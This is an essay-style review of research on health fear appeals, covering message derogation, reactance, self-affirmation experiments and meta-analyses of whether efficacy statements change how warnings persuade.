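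Liberman and Chaiken (1992) replicated the result with coffee-drinking women and looked at how they had read the article. These women read it closely, including the unwelcome parts, and were more critical than other women of the passages linking caffeine to the disease. This response differs from defensive avoidance and is harder to recognise as defensive, because an unbiased reader would also criticise the evidence carefully.

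Sherman and Kunda (1989) gave readers one of two versions of an article, in which caffeine either worsened a serious disease or slowed it. Heavy caffeine consumers resisted the first version, and light consumers resisted the second. Resistant readers listed fewer strengths in the study's method and rated its parts, including the prestige of the research institutions, as less sound. Prior beliefs could explain some of this, since people who think coffee is unhealthy probably drink less of it. The readers still rated the strong parts of the method above the weak ones, so whatever biased them did not stop them from judging the evidence.

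The women in the caffeine experiments had reason to feel both afraid and criticised. Researchers have used self-affirmation to separate the two. Steele's 1988 theory holds that people want to see themselves as moral, sensible and capable. If they can satisfy that wish another way, such as by thinking about a value they hold dear, they should have less need to dispute a message that makes them look foolish.

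Sherman and colleagues tested this on 60 women at Stanford, 28 of whom drank coffee. The women ranked five values, including religious, political and aesthetic ones, and then read the caffeine article. Afterwards half of them filled in a questionnaire about the value they had ranked highest, and the other half about the value they had ranked lowest. The women then rated how far they accepted the article's conclusions, from 1 to 9:

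| | Coffee drinkers | Non-drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked value | 4.15 | 6.22 |
| Highest-ranked value | 7.23 | 5.81 |

Affirmation made no significant difference to the non-drinkers, but it turned the coffee drinkers from the most sceptical group into the most accepting. Affirmed coffee drinkers also expressed a stronger intention to cut down on caffeine than those who were not affirmed (6.10 against 2.73). The affirmed women felt better about themselves but were not in a better mood, so mood doesn't explain the change.

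The effect is suspiciously large. The reported statistics imply that the two groups of coffee drinkers differed by a d of about 2.2 after a short questionnaire, more than seven times the average effect of a fear appeal. Each group had about 14 women, so the true effect is probably much smaller.

In a second experiment, 61 sexually experienced students wrote for five minutes about a value and then watched a 12-minute video about people living with AIDS. Those who had written about their most important value considered themselves at greater risk of HIV than the others did. They were also more likely to buy condoms, which the experimenter was selling for ten cents each.

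These experiments are better evidence about acceptance than about derogation. The women in the caffeine experiment also listed the thoughts they had while reading, and coders counted remarks such as "The study was poor, it had no control group" as negative. The affirmation came after the reading, so it could hardly have changed those thoughts. But Liberman and Chaiken's work suggests that the coffee drinkers, who rejected the article's conclusion, should have had more critical thoughts than the non-drinkers, and they did not.

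Self-affirmation leaves both the danger and the available remedies unchanged, so if it reduces resistance, a missing remedy cannot be the whole cause of that resistance. But self-image may not explain all of the reduction either. Pavey et al. found that affirmation also weakened people's reactance to prohibitions, and it might make some readers less afraid. According to *The route to improve the effectiveness of negative PSAs*, affirmation does not help when the affirmed value matters less to people than the part of themselves under threat.

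Self-image doesn't explain every case of defensiveness. People who tested positive for the imaginary enzyme deficiency had done nothing foolish, yet they still played it down. The wish to relieve fear, or ordinary doubt, explains their reaction better. A cheap and easy remedy such as sunscreen should calm a frightened patient, but it might embarrass a proud one who could have been using it all along.

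### When a warning seems exaggerated

All of these explanations assume that something other than the evidence is pushing people to reject a warning. Often nothing is. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 1% chance that a mole is cancerous. The patient also believes that this doctor raises the alarm over 90% of cancerous moles and, being cautious, over 20% of harmless ones. When the doctor raises the alarm, the patient should put the chance of cancer at about 4%:

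(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04

If the doctor spoke as though cancer were likely, this patient can reasonably say that the doctor exaggerated, even without feeling terror or pride. The patient may also book a biopsy, because a 4% chance of cancer is worth checking.

People may also doubt a warning because they doubt the sender. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* counts concern about deception as a separate motive for resisting, alongside threats to freedom and reluctance to change. A patient who knows that the dermatologist sells sunscreen has a reason to check the doctor's figures. Recommending sunscreen as a remedy could then increase the patient's suspicion, especially if it is for sale in the office.

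Both motive and judgement usually affect how people respond to a warning. Kunda argues that people cannot simply believe what they like, but have to build a case that seems reasonable to them. One of her examples is an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies of whether it deters crime. After reading a single study, both sides moved towards its conclusion. Once the experimenters supplied criticisms to choose from, both sides found more fault with the study they disagreed with. A warning with obvious errors should therefore draw attacks from frightened and calm readers alike, because the errors give frightened readers material for their case.

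If affirmation makes people more open-minded, it should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents* notes that affirmation researchers have generally used high-quality information that an objective reader ought to accept. Official health advice often describes an ideal without much thought for whether people will find it reasonable. With advice of that kind, as the title indicates, affirmation can leave adolescents less persuaded. Their remaining resistance seems to come more from judging the advice on its merits than from protecting themselves against a threat.

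### What derogation scales ask

Researchers usually measure message derogation by asking people whether they agree with short statements. *Informing drinkers* used the three-item Brief Reactance to Health Warnings Scale to study alcohol labels. People rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree that a warning annoys them, that it is an attempt to manipulate them, and that the harm it describes is "overblown".

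Other researchers use almost the same statements to measure different things. Moussaoui and colleagues counted agreement that health information "has been exaggerated" as denial, whereas Witte had counted it as message derogation. *Development and psychometric assessment of cutaneous leishmaniasis prevention behaviors questionnaire* lists perceived manipulation as one of the three standard forms of fear control in Witte's model, along with defensive avoidance and message minimisation. Yet in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, "The message tried to manipulate me" belongs to Dillard and Shen's scale of threats to freedom, which are supposed to cause reactance. A patient who agrees with such a statement could therefore be counted as frightened in one study and angry in another.

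When a patient ticks "agree" to say a warning is overblown, the answer doesn't show why. The patient may be panicking, hate being told what to do, have sunbathed all their life, or have spotted a statistical error. Changing "overblown" to "distorted" or "misleading" would not help, because those words also describe the message, and the description might be accurate. *Informing drinkers* measured the believability of each warning separately, which at least shows whether people who found a warning annoying also disbelieved it.

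Scales can also produce results that are hard to interpret. In Moussaoui and colleagues' study, people with more perceived efficacy scored higher on denial, the reverse of what Witte's model predicts. The average denial score was 3.86 out of 5, even though most of the group intended to adopt healthier habits. People with high denial scores also reported less of the other two defensive responses in the questionnaire. This pattern would make more sense if high scores meant that people had rejected the claim of exaggeration. The finding is weak evidence, because only two of the three denial statements were consistent enough to keep, and even those two did not agree well.

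To separate motive from judgement, researchers have to vary something other than the wording of the questions. Kunda varied whether the same article was bad news for the reader. An experimenter could also give some readers stronger evidence for the warning, which should persuade those who doubted it on its merits more readily than those with a motive to reject it. If changing "you must" to "you could" in the warning removes the hostility, reactance is the more likely explanation.

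Measuring efficacy after the message also makes it hard to separate cause from effect. If a survey finds that people who derogate a warning have little faith in the remedy, their defensiveness may have caused that lack of faith, since people who don't want to change a habit have a motive to doubt the remedy. In *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, heavy caffeine users who responded defensively to a warning also gave lower ratings to the severity of the risk, to how well cutting down would work and to their own ability to do it.

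### From the message to the messenger

People can give a message a low rating without attacking whoever sent it. The smokers in Brown's experiment rated their booklets on scales from clever to stupid and from having no weaknesses to having significant ones. A smoker could choose the worst answer each time without having any opinion of the booklet's writers. Likewise, a patient may think a leaflet on skin cancer is overblown and still go back to the same dermatologist the following year.

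The word "manipulate" is closer to an accusation because it implies intent by whoever wrote the warning. But it can mean anything from a complaint about sad music in an advertisement to a charge of fraud. To establish source derogation, a researcher has to ask about the sender's competence, honesty and motives, or find out whether people would still trust the sender on another subject. Reynolds-Tylus cites separate experiments for unfavourable judgements of the message and of its source, and a researcher who measures only one cannot assume the other.

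The explanations also differ in why people turn on the messenger. Frightened people need to believe the danger isn't real, so they should attack the sender's competence or honesty and lose interest once they feel safe. People in reactance resent the sender for giving orders, whether or not the danger is real. People defending their self-image will mostly criticise the evidence, but may also criticise the reputation of the institutions behind it, as Sherman and Kunda's readers did. Sceptics will question the sender's record or financial interests to judge the claim, and should stop if the record is good. The last column of the table shows what each explanation implies about a remedy that people believe works.

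| Mechanism | Trigger | Typical response | Predicted effect of adding a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear relief | A frightening danger that people feel unable to reduce | Denial, avoidance, jokes; doubts about the sender's competence or honesty | Fewer attacks |
| Reactance | A forceful demand, or a threat to a valued freedom | Anger, counterargument, hostility to the sender | Fewer attacks if people can choose, more if the remedy is an order |
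| Protecting self-image | Evidence that one's own conduct has been foolish or harmful | Close criticism of the evidence | Uncertain; an easy remedy may add to the embarrassment |
| Reasoned discounting | Weak evidence, or a sender with a poor record or something to sell | Calling the warning exaggerated; checking the sender's claims | Little change, or more suspicion if the sender profits |

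## Do frightening messages without efficacy backfire?

A warning may change people's attitudes towards the advice, their intentions to follow it or their behaviour, whatever they think of the warning itself. Most evidence on fear appeals concerns these outcomes.

Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the hypothesis that a frightening message backfires if it offers no remedy. The strong version is that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement does harm, leaving people less inclined to protect themselves than if they had received a milder message or none. The weak version is that it only works less well than a fear appeal with an efficacy statement, and may have no effect.

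Suppose researchers give four groups of patients a talk on skin care. The talk is either bland or frightening, and it either explains how well sunscreen works or leaves sunscreen out. The patients then rate from 0 to 100 how firmly they intend to use sunscreen, and the standard deviation is 20. The average ratings are:

| | Sunscreen left out | Sunscreen explained |
|---|---|---|
| Bland talk | 50 | 54 |
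| Frightening talk | 52 | 64 |

The frightening talk raises intentions by d = (52 − 50) / 20 = 0.1 when it leaves out sunscreen and by d = (64 − 54) / 20 = 0.5 when it explains sunscreen. These results would support the weak hypothesis. The strong hypothesis would require the frightened patients in the first column to score below 50. They do score below 64, but that shows only that frightened patients benefit from hearing about sunscreen.

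### Six experiments on behaviour

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) limited its meta-analysis to experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently, as with the four groups of patients, and measured what people did afterwards. Only six experiments qualified.

Threat improved behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31), and efficacy improved behaviour when threat was high (d = 0.71). Neither had a reliable effect without the other, as both Rogers's and Witte's theories predict.

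The strong hypothesis depends on what threat did to people with low efficacy. Ten Hoor and colleagues, who included Peters, Ruiter and Kok, described the effect as negative and "almost significant". Six experiments could easily produce a slightly negative average by chance even if threat had no effect on these people, so the result is a reason for caution more than evidence of harm. Peters and colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only when pilot studies show that the campaign raises efficacy. This advice makes sense even if the strong hypothesis is wrong, because a campaign that has no effect still wastes money.

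### A larger pool of studies

Tannenbaum and colleagues included any experiment that gave one group a more frightening message than another and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour, whether or not it also varied efficacy. Of the 430 reports they considered, 127 qualified, with 248 samples and 27,372 people in total. When an experiment allowed several comparisons, they compared the most frightening message with no message. If that wasn't possible, they used a neutral message for comparison, or the least frightening message if there was no neutral one.

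Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43 across 92 samples, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of averages that fits the data reasonably well) from 0.31 to 0.55. Messages without one averaged 0.21 across 154 samples, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.29. The intervals don't overlap, so fear appeals seem to work better with an efficacy statement. The lower interval is entirely above zero, so fear appeals without a statement still persuade people on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues therefore accepted the weak hypothesis and rejected the strong one.

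After this result, the strong hypothesis is hard to defend as a general rule. The size of the benefit from efficacy statements is less certain, because the two averages come mostly from different experiments, on different topics and audiences. Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared messages that recommend a single action, such as a vaccination, with messages that recommend a repeated one, such as exercise. The averages were again 0.43 and 0.21, with the higher figure for single actions. If efficacy statements were more common in messages about single actions, some of their apparent benefit would come from recommending something easy. Tannenbaum and colleagues say that regression analyses gave the same results as their simple comparisons, but they did not print those analyses.

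### Which kind of efficacy statement helps?

Tannenbaum and colleagues put any message with an efficacy statement into one group, whether it said that the remedy works, that the reader can manage it, or both. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds of statement. They included only experiments that measured intentions or behaviour and were described in enough detail to show what the message said about efficacy. Of 821 manuscripts available by September 2019, 84 qualified, giving 158 comparisons and 19,736 people. Albarracín worked on both meta-analyses, and more than half of Tannenbaum and colleagues' sample reappears in the second, so it is partly a closer look at the same evidence.

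Bigsby and Albarracín also separated messages that omit efficacy from messages that disparage the remedy, a distinction earlier meta-analyses had not made. One version of an HIV message stated that condoms prevent infection. A version that disparaged condoms read, "Even while using a condom, it is possible to become infected with HIV".

Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the remedy works, and 0.18 without any statement about whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the action made no apparent difference (0.29 with such a statement, 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín advise always saying that the recommended action works.

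Bigsby and Albarracín's evidence on self-efficacy is more limited than the number of comparisons suggests. Of the 44 comparisons in which the message reassured people about their own ability, 37 also said that the remedy works, which leaves seven with reassurance alone. Only one of the 84 manuscripts, a 1987 experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, varied the two kinds of statement independently. Bigsby and Albarracín have therefore shown fairly well that reassurance adds little to a message that already says the remedy works, but they could not show whether it would help someone who knows that quitting smoking works and doubts only their ability to quit.

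The messages that disparaged the remedy ought to be the best case for the strong hypothesis, since they tell frightened people that nothing will help. Yet even these messages had a small positive effect on average:

| What the fear appeal said | Comparisons | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy does not work well | 17 | 0.23 |
| The remedy is hard to carry out | 10 | 0.09 |
| Both | 8 | 0.17 |

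The second figure is compatible with no effect. All three come from few experiments, probably because researchers consider it unethical to undermine people's confidence in a remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín offer two explanations for the positive numbers. Experimenters may have written their frightening messages more persuasively in other respects, or any mention of efficacy, even a discouraging one, may prompt people to consider what they could do. Another possibility is that the readers didn't believe condoms are useless.

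### Statements and beliefs

A 2014 meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues covered interventions meant to raise people's sense of risk, only some of which were fear appeals. It sorted them by what people came to believe rather than by what the message said. Bigsby and Albarracín's summary gives the effects on intentions and behaviour relative to interventions that had not raised the beliefs in question. The effect was 0.38 for interventions that raised belief in the remedy alone (8 studies) and 0.98 for those that also raised people's confidence in themselves (7 studies).

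If these figures are right, self-efficacy matters a great deal, and the usual statements are too weak to raise it. "It'll be easy, don't worry" may not convince a smoker who has failed to quit four times. But nobody randomly assigned people to gain confidence. An unusually good intervention might raise confidence and separately change behaviour, so the 0.98 could overstate the effect of confidence.

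The older meta-analyses are similarly hard to reconcile. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found similar effects for statements about the remedy (between 0.26 and 0.34) and statements about people's ability (between 0.23 and 0.35). In 2007 de Hoog, Stroebe and de Wit examined only statements about the remedy, testing whether they strengthen the effect of describing a danger as severe or the reader as vulnerable. The effects were between 0.09 and 0.14, and none were significant. These figures give little support to the weak hypothesis, although Tannenbaum and colleagues count the meta-analysis as support for it. De Hoog and colleagues had only 12 samples with remedy statements for intentions and 6 for behaviour, so they could have missed a real effect.

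### Threats with and without a remedy in the same experiment

The best way to test either hypothesis is to compare threats with and without an efficacy statement in the same experiment, because the topic, audience and questions stay the same. Tannenbaum and colleagues' list of effect sizes contains 21 such pairs. In 18 of them, threat worked better when the message said the remedy works or made it look easy. The median effect of threat was 0.48 with an efficacy statement and −0.01 without one. In 11 pairs, threat without an efficacy statement had a negative effect, though none of those samples was large enough to rule out an effect of zero.

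These medians suggest that a frightening message without a remedy typically has no effect, which falls between the two hypotheses. They agree well with Peters and colleagues' six experiments, even though most of the 21 pairs concern attitudes and intentions rather than behaviour. So the two meta-analyses can't differ only because Peters and colleagues insisted on behaviour. Comparing messages within experiments seems to matter at least as much. But a median gives a sample of 10 people the same weight as one of 1,540, and the largest sample, from a 2014 experiment by Duke and colleagues, showed a clear benefit from threat alone.

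The results vary widely, as five of the pairs illustrate. They come from Duke and colleagues, Wurtele and Maddux, Wong and Cappella (2009), Smalec and Klingle (2000), and Ordoñana and colleagues (2009):

| Experiment | People in each comparison | Threat without efficacy statement | Threat with efficacy statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smalec and Klingle | 22 and 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Wong and Cappella | 277 and 278 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
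| Duke and colleagues | 1,540 and 970 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Ordoñana and colleagues | 45 and 47 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Wurtele and Maddux | 40 and 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

Wong and Cappella's experiment best illustrates the weak hypothesis. They tested anti-smoking messages on smokers and found that threat had no effect on intentions to quit unless the message also addressed efficacy. Each comparison included over 270 people, so the estimate is fairly precise, and the effect of threat alone probably lies between about −0.25 and 0.23.

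Wurtele and Maddux urged women to exercise, and frightening them had a very large effect (1.42) when the message contained no efficacy statement. The effect of threat was 0.75 when the message said that exercise prevents heart attacks, and −0.11 when it said only that exercising would be easy. Each figure compares frightened women with less frightened women who read the same message about efficacy, so threat probably added little where reassurance alone had persuaded the less frightened women to exercise. This is more likely than reassurance cancelling the effect of threat. With 40 women in each comparison, chance could also account for much of the difference, since the true effect without an efficacy statement could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.1.

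The two audiences also started with different beliefs. Most women know how to go for a walk and expect it to do them good, whereas many smokers have tried to quit and failed. This explanation also fits an experiment in which Ordoñana and colleagues warned people about tetanus. The threat worked about equally well whether or not they praised the vaccine, perhaps because people already trusted it.

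Smalec and Klingle's result looks most like a real backfire. Their messages urged people with bulimia to seek help, and the low-efficacy version told them it would "probably be pretty difficult to admit to some stranger". With that version, the threat seems to have made people less likely to seek help. But the comparison included only 22 people, so the true effect could plausibly be zero.

Bigsby and Albarracín did a similar analysis of only the frightened groups. In 19 comparisons with 2,166 people, those who received positive information about efficacy scored 0.79 higher on intentions and behaviour than those who received negative information or none. The difference was 0.73 for statements about the remedy alone and 0.81 for both kinds of statement, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

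That 0.79 is far larger than the gap of 0.17 between their averages for messages that did and did not vouch for the remedy, partly because the two numbers measure different things. In the sunscreen example, explaining the remedy raises frightened patients' intentions by 0.6, (64 − 52) / 20, while the effect of fear rises by only 0.4, from 0.1 to 0.5. The 0.6 is larger because it includes the explanation's own benefit, which calm people also get. It is the relevant figure for a health office deciding whether to add advice to a frightening leaflet, while the 0.4 is relevant to whether fear requires a remedy.

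### What an average can hide

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that there are "no identified circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This conclusion is about the average effects of whole categories of message, and individual messages may still do harm. By their statistics, about 85% of the variation between samples reflects real differences and the rest is chance. For samples averaging 110 people, this implies that the true effects have a standard deviation of roughly 0.46. If the true effects of messages without an efficacy statement follow a bell curve with that spread around their average of 0.21, about a third are below zero.

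This is a rough calculation, and some of the spread will come from poor experiments. Bigsby and Albarracín attribute only 23% of the variation to real differences, even though their pool of experiments overlaps heavily. They took that figure from a model that already allows for real differences between studies, so it probably understates them. If the larger figure is more accurate, many messages without a remedy backfire slightly, many others work, and researchers can't yet predict which.

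About 60% of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples consisted of university students, and about 80% of the measurements took place on the day of the message, so the averages may not hold for other people or at later times. A student may intend to use sunscreen that day but forget by summer. The effect could also grow over time, if So is right that frightened people look for a remedy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that unwelcome results were missing from their data. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, one version of one test suggested some publication bias, but correcting for it barely changed the average effect.

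The evidence is also harder to apply to a theory about fear because only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how frightened people were. In those samples, the messages made people more frightened than the comparison groups, by an average d of 1.00. In the other 177, a message may have failed because it frightened people too much, as Witte's model would have it, or because it didn't frighten them at all.

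### The dispute over cigarette warnings

In 2018 Kok and four colleagues, including Peters and Ruiter, renewed the argument in an article whose title calls the belief in fear appeals false. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarises their case as two claims: no convincing experiment shows that fear appeals change health behaviour in people with low self-efficacy, and smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting. If both are true, nobody has good grounds to expect frightening pictures on cigarette packs to work.

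Moussaoui and colleagues list seven published commentaries on the article. Malouff agreed about the value of experiments. Brewer, Hall and Noar objected that pictorial warnings do increase quitting. White and Albarracín defended the laboratory evidence that fear appeals change behaviour. The two sides agreed that threats have at best small effects on people with low efficacy unless something raises that efficacy, but they continued to disagree about whether such threats do harm.

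Both sides can cite good evidence because they mean different things by low efficacy. Kok and colleagues mean people who doubt that they can change. Most of the 154 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues use against the strong hypothesis received messages that merely lacked an efficacy statement, and many of the people in them were probably already confident. Kok and colleagues are right that the larger meta-analysis can't rule out that the whole 0.21 effect came from confident people, while those who doubted that they could change were unaffected or worse off. But the best evidence that threats harm such doubters is a non-significant average from six experiments.

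Kok's group also argues that fear appeals are popular because people intuitively expect them to work. Ten Hoor and colleagues asked 93 students to guess how the smokers in Brown's experiment, or the drinkers in a similar one, had responded to the distressing booklets. The students expected those booklets to persuade better than milder ones. The researchers then told them that the distressing pictures had provoked defensive reactions, and explained why. A week later, the students still expected distressing booklets on a different topic to work better. This suggests that people trust fear appeals for reasons other than evidence, though the students' expectation might have been correct for an audience that had a remedy.

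Later work has not settled the matter. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment in which women from the community read an article that was either threatening or not, and that either tried to boost efficacy or did not. The researchers expected threat to work best with the efficacy boost, but threat did not strengthen intentions to take precautions. The boost raised the women's confidence in their ability to take the precautions, but not their belief that the precautions work. Since belief in the remedy seems to matter most in Bigsby and Albarracín's data, the experiment did not really test the combination that should have worked, which is a threat together with a stronger belief in the remedy.

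### Attitudes to the advice, not to the message

None of the outcomes in these meta-analyses is derogation. The pooled attitudes concern the danger or the advice, as in "I don't like speeding", and the behaviours include seeking help and getting vaccinated. The smokers in Wong and Cappella's experiment who heard no efficacy message may have been hostile, indifferent or sad, and an effect of −0.01 on their intentions is compatible with any of these. Witte and Allen, unusually, also pooled data on defensive responses, which their abstract treats separately from persuasion.

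## Does low efficacy make people derogate the message or its source?

The abstract of *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* reports that strong fear appeals with low-efficacy messages "produce the greatest levels of defensive responses". If that is right, patients frightened by a dermatologist would call the warning nonsense more often when the dermatologist recommends nothing than when the dermatologist recommends sunscreen.

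Fewer researchers have measured defensive responses than persuasion, and their studies are harder to interpret. Some researchers varied what a message said about the remedy, while others only asked people how much confidence they had in it. Most asked people what they thought of the message but not of its source. Few checked whether people who dismissed a warning then did less about the danger.

### The pooled correlations

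*Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur* (Allen and Witte, 2004), a shortened French version of the meta-analysis, reports that stronger fear appeals were associated with more defensive responses (r = 0.20). This correlation is slightly larger than those with attitudes (0.14), intentions (0.11) or behaviour (0.15). Messages that made a stronger case for the remedy were associated with fewer defensive responses (r = −0.11). For two groups of equal size, correlations of 0.20 and 0.11 are equivalent to d values of about 0.4 and 0.2.

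Both effects are small, and the meta-analysis pools defensive avoidance, denial and reactance, so neither effect is specific to derogation. A patient who stopped thinking about skin cancer counts the same as one who called the leaflet a lie.

The abstract's claim could also be true without the combination of fear and low efficacy having any special effect. Suppose patients rate from 0 to 100 how exaggerated a talk on skin cancer was, and the standard deviation is 20. A frightening talk adds 8 points (a d of 0.4), and leaving out sunscreen adds 4 (a d of 0.2):

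| | Sunscreen explained | Sunscreen left out |
|---|---|---|
| Bland talk | 40 | 44 |
| Frightening talk | 48 | 52 |

The frightening talk without a remedy gets the worst rating, as in the abstract. But leaving out sunscreen changes the ratings just as much among patients who heard the bland talk and have little fear to control. Under Witte's model, leaving out the remedy should affect only frightened patients' ratings, so the four ratings might be 40, 40, 40 and 52, with the 52 for the frightening talk without sunscreen.

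Telling the two patterns apart requires a test for an interaction, that is, whether the effect of leaving out the remedy depends on how frightening the message is. Allen and Witte ran this test with an ordinary analysis of variance, but only for persuasion. The interaction was not significant, though they had few studies and could have missed one. A separate test of the specific pattern that Witte's model predicts was significant, but the results also fitted a model in which the effects of threat and efficacy add up. For defensive responses they report only the separate correlations, which are what the additive table would produce. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that a missing remedy goes with slightly more defensiveness, but not that it turns fear into defensiveness.

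### Is fear the link?

In Witte's account, low efficacy heightens fear, and fear then produces the defensive response. Her own 1994 experiment did not find that low efficacy heightened fear. Rippetoe and Rogers had found some support for that link in a 1987 study of adaptive and maladaptive ways of coping with a health threat. According to Li, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *When Cigarette Smoking Meets COVID-19*, people in the 1987 study who had more faith in the remedy, or in their own ability to use it, were less afraid.

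Maladaptive coping is a much broader category than derogation. It includes fatalism, which means accepting a danger as unchangeable. A fatalistic patient may fully agree with a dermatologist's warning. Evidence that low efficacy leads to maladaptive coping is therefore not necessarily evidence that it leads people to derogate a warning.

Later studies have not consistently confirmed the link between efficacy and fear. Li and colleagues cite one in which people with more faith in the remedy were more afraid, and others that found no relationship. For their own study in August 2020, 747 American smokers read a news story about the dangers of smoking, COVID-19, or both. As in the first study they cite, smokers with more confidence in quitting were more frightened. More frightened smokers also had stronger intentions to quit. Perhaps people who believe they can escape a danger find it easier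 to take seriously. Every story ended with advice on what to do, so the differences in confidence came from the smokers and not from the stories.

The evidence on whether fear produces defensive responses is just as mixed. Of the seven studies in Popova's review that tested this prediction, two supported it, two contradicted it and three had mixed results. Fear may affect some defensive responses differently from others. Roberto and colleagues cite a 2015 study by De Meulenaer and colleagues in which more frightened people derogated the message more, but also two studies in which more frightened people avoided the subject less. Someone worried about a disease has a good reason to keep reading about it, but may still complain about how the information is presented.

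### Students and social distancing

Roberto and colleagues tested both kinds of response early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed 284 students in communication classes at a large university in the American Southwest in early April 2020, and analyzed the answers of the 164 who completed a second survey about 30 days later. In the first survey, the students rated how serious COVID-19 was, how likely they were to catch it, and how effective and easy social distancing was. They also reported how much the information they had read online about the virus frightened them, whether they tuned the subject out, and whether they thought the information was exaggerated. In the second survey, they reported how often they had avoided public places and gatherings. The study was not an experiment, so it can show only which responses went together.

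In the model, threat, efficacy and fear together explained 55% of the variance in defensive avoidance but only 20% of the variance in message derogation, or how exaggerated students found the information. Even these percentages overstate the support for the theory, because a relationship adds to the variance explained whether or not it runs in the predicted direction.

Students with more perceived efficacy avoided the subject less and derogated the information less. This is the result that best supports the idea that a remedy reduces hostility. It contradicts one of Witte's original propositions, even though most people would expect it from the model. In 1992 she held that thoughts about efficacy are unrelated to defensive responses, because fear alone causes those responses. Popova's review had already found four studies that contradicted this proposition, three that supported it and six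 with mixed results.

Students with higher efficacy scores had modestly lower derogation scores. The researchers multiplied the two efficacy ratings to get a scale from 1 to 25, and each extra point went with a derogation score about 0.05 lower on a five-point scale. If the 0.05 is in the scales' own units, as its size suggests, students one standard deviation apart in efficacy differed by about a quarter of a point in derogation.

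The results for fear did not match the model's predictions. Students who were more frightened avoided the subject less, and fear was not significantly related to derogation. The estimate was slightly negative (−0.13), so more frightened students were, if anything, less inclined to call the information exaggerated.

This result makes it hard to argue that frightened people generally derogate warnings, but it doesn't rule out the narrower claim that they do so when they see no remedy. The researchers estimated a single relationship between fear and derogation for all the students and didn't test whether it differed for those with low efficacy. Few students can have felt helpless anyway, since on average they rated the ease and effectiveness of social distancing at about 4 out of 5.

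Fear control also can't be ruled out, because the students reported their fear and their derogation in the same survey. A student who was terrified in March and decided that the reports were overblown might have been calm by April. If derogation relieves fear, it would produce the flat or negative relationship that the researchers found.

But the results also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve fear control. A student who honestly thinks the danger is exaggerated will be less afraid and see less point in staying at home. Disbelief would then explain the lack of fear and part of the low efficacy. The average derogation score was 3.09, close to the middle of the scale. The question was about online information in general, so a student in April 2020 could believe every official warning and still think that much of what people posted about the virus was exaggerated.

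Roberto and colleagues suggest the unexpected results may also have arisen because people were hearing so much about COVID-19 that they could hardly avoid or dismiss it. The researchers still conclude that the model's variables "do an inadequate job explaining the fear control process". On this evidence, efficacy predicts derogation better than fear does, which is a problem for a theory in which efficacy affects derogation through fear.

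### Changing what people hear about the remedy

An experiment could show whether a missing remedy causes derogation. Researchers would give all participants the same frightening message, varying only the information about the remedy, and then ask them whether the message was exaggerated or manipulative.

Moussaoui and colleagues used a similar design with the Red Cross course on chronic disease. Adding practical advice did not significantly change any of the three defensive responses they measured. It also made no difference to perceived efficacy, which averaged 17.55 out of 20, so the experiment could not show how people react when they feel helpless.

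The researchers could still compare participants with one another. Those who perceived more efficacy were less likely to push the subject out of their minds (a coefficient of −0.32) or to console themselves by thinking, for example, that doctors will find a cure (−0.19). They scored slightly higher on the denial scale (0.14), but that scale was unreliable. Perceived threat was not significantly related to any of the three responses.

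*The role of coping appraisal in reactions to fear appeals* (2003) gives the theory more support. Information about the threat increased fear control but not danger control. People who judged themselves more able to deal with the danger, a judgement called coping appraisal, showed less fear control and more danger control. This agrees with the pooled correlations. But fear control is again a general category, and people who dismiss a danger may also have less faith in ways of preventing it.

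*Design and evaluation of two educational media in the form of animation* tested an animation and a game that taught adolescent girls to protect themselves from cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin disease. Girls in both groups later scored lower than a control group on avoidance, on playing down the message and on feeling manipulated. The researchers credited the combination of threat and efficacy. They may be right, but neither group received the threat alone, so the study cannot isolate the effect of efficacy. Playing an educational game may also have made girls view health education more favourably for other reasons.

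Other experiments have varied the threat without varying efficacy. In one, described by ten Hoor and colleagues, Brown and a colleague showed regular drinkers booklets with more or less distressing pictures. The more distressing pictures provoked significant defensive reactions only in drinkers who had more alcohol-related problems and also tended to cope with difficulties by denying them. These drinkers may have doubted that they could cut down, but they also had the most to be ashamed of, so a threat to their self-image would explain the result equally well.

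In the most relevant experiment, by Quick and colleagues, a stronger case for the remedy made readers less dismissive, apparently because they felt less pressured. If that is how remedies usually reduce derogation, campaigners should focus less on calming people down and more on giving them something they can do without feeling pressured.

Advice about the remedy can irritate people too. *Developing Tobacco Risk Communications for Young Adults Susceptible to Dual Use* measured reactance to risk messages and to efficacy messages, and surveyed 286 young American adults about the efficacy messages in 2022. Reactance to these messages was 0.30 points higher among people aged 18 to 25 than among those aged 26 to 35. Differences between readers accounted for 26% to 50% of the variation in the study's three outcomes, and differences between messages for 1% to 25%, so some readers evidently respond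 well to an efficacy message that others dislike.

### Do people who derogate a warning do less?

Under Witte's model, a person is in either danger control or fear control, so people who derogate a warning should not follow its advice. The pooled correlation between the two kinds of response is negative, as the model predicts, but it is only −0.18. Defensiveness therefore accounts for about 3% of the variation in whether people accept the advice (0.18 squared), so many people must both derogate the warning and accept its advice, or do neither.

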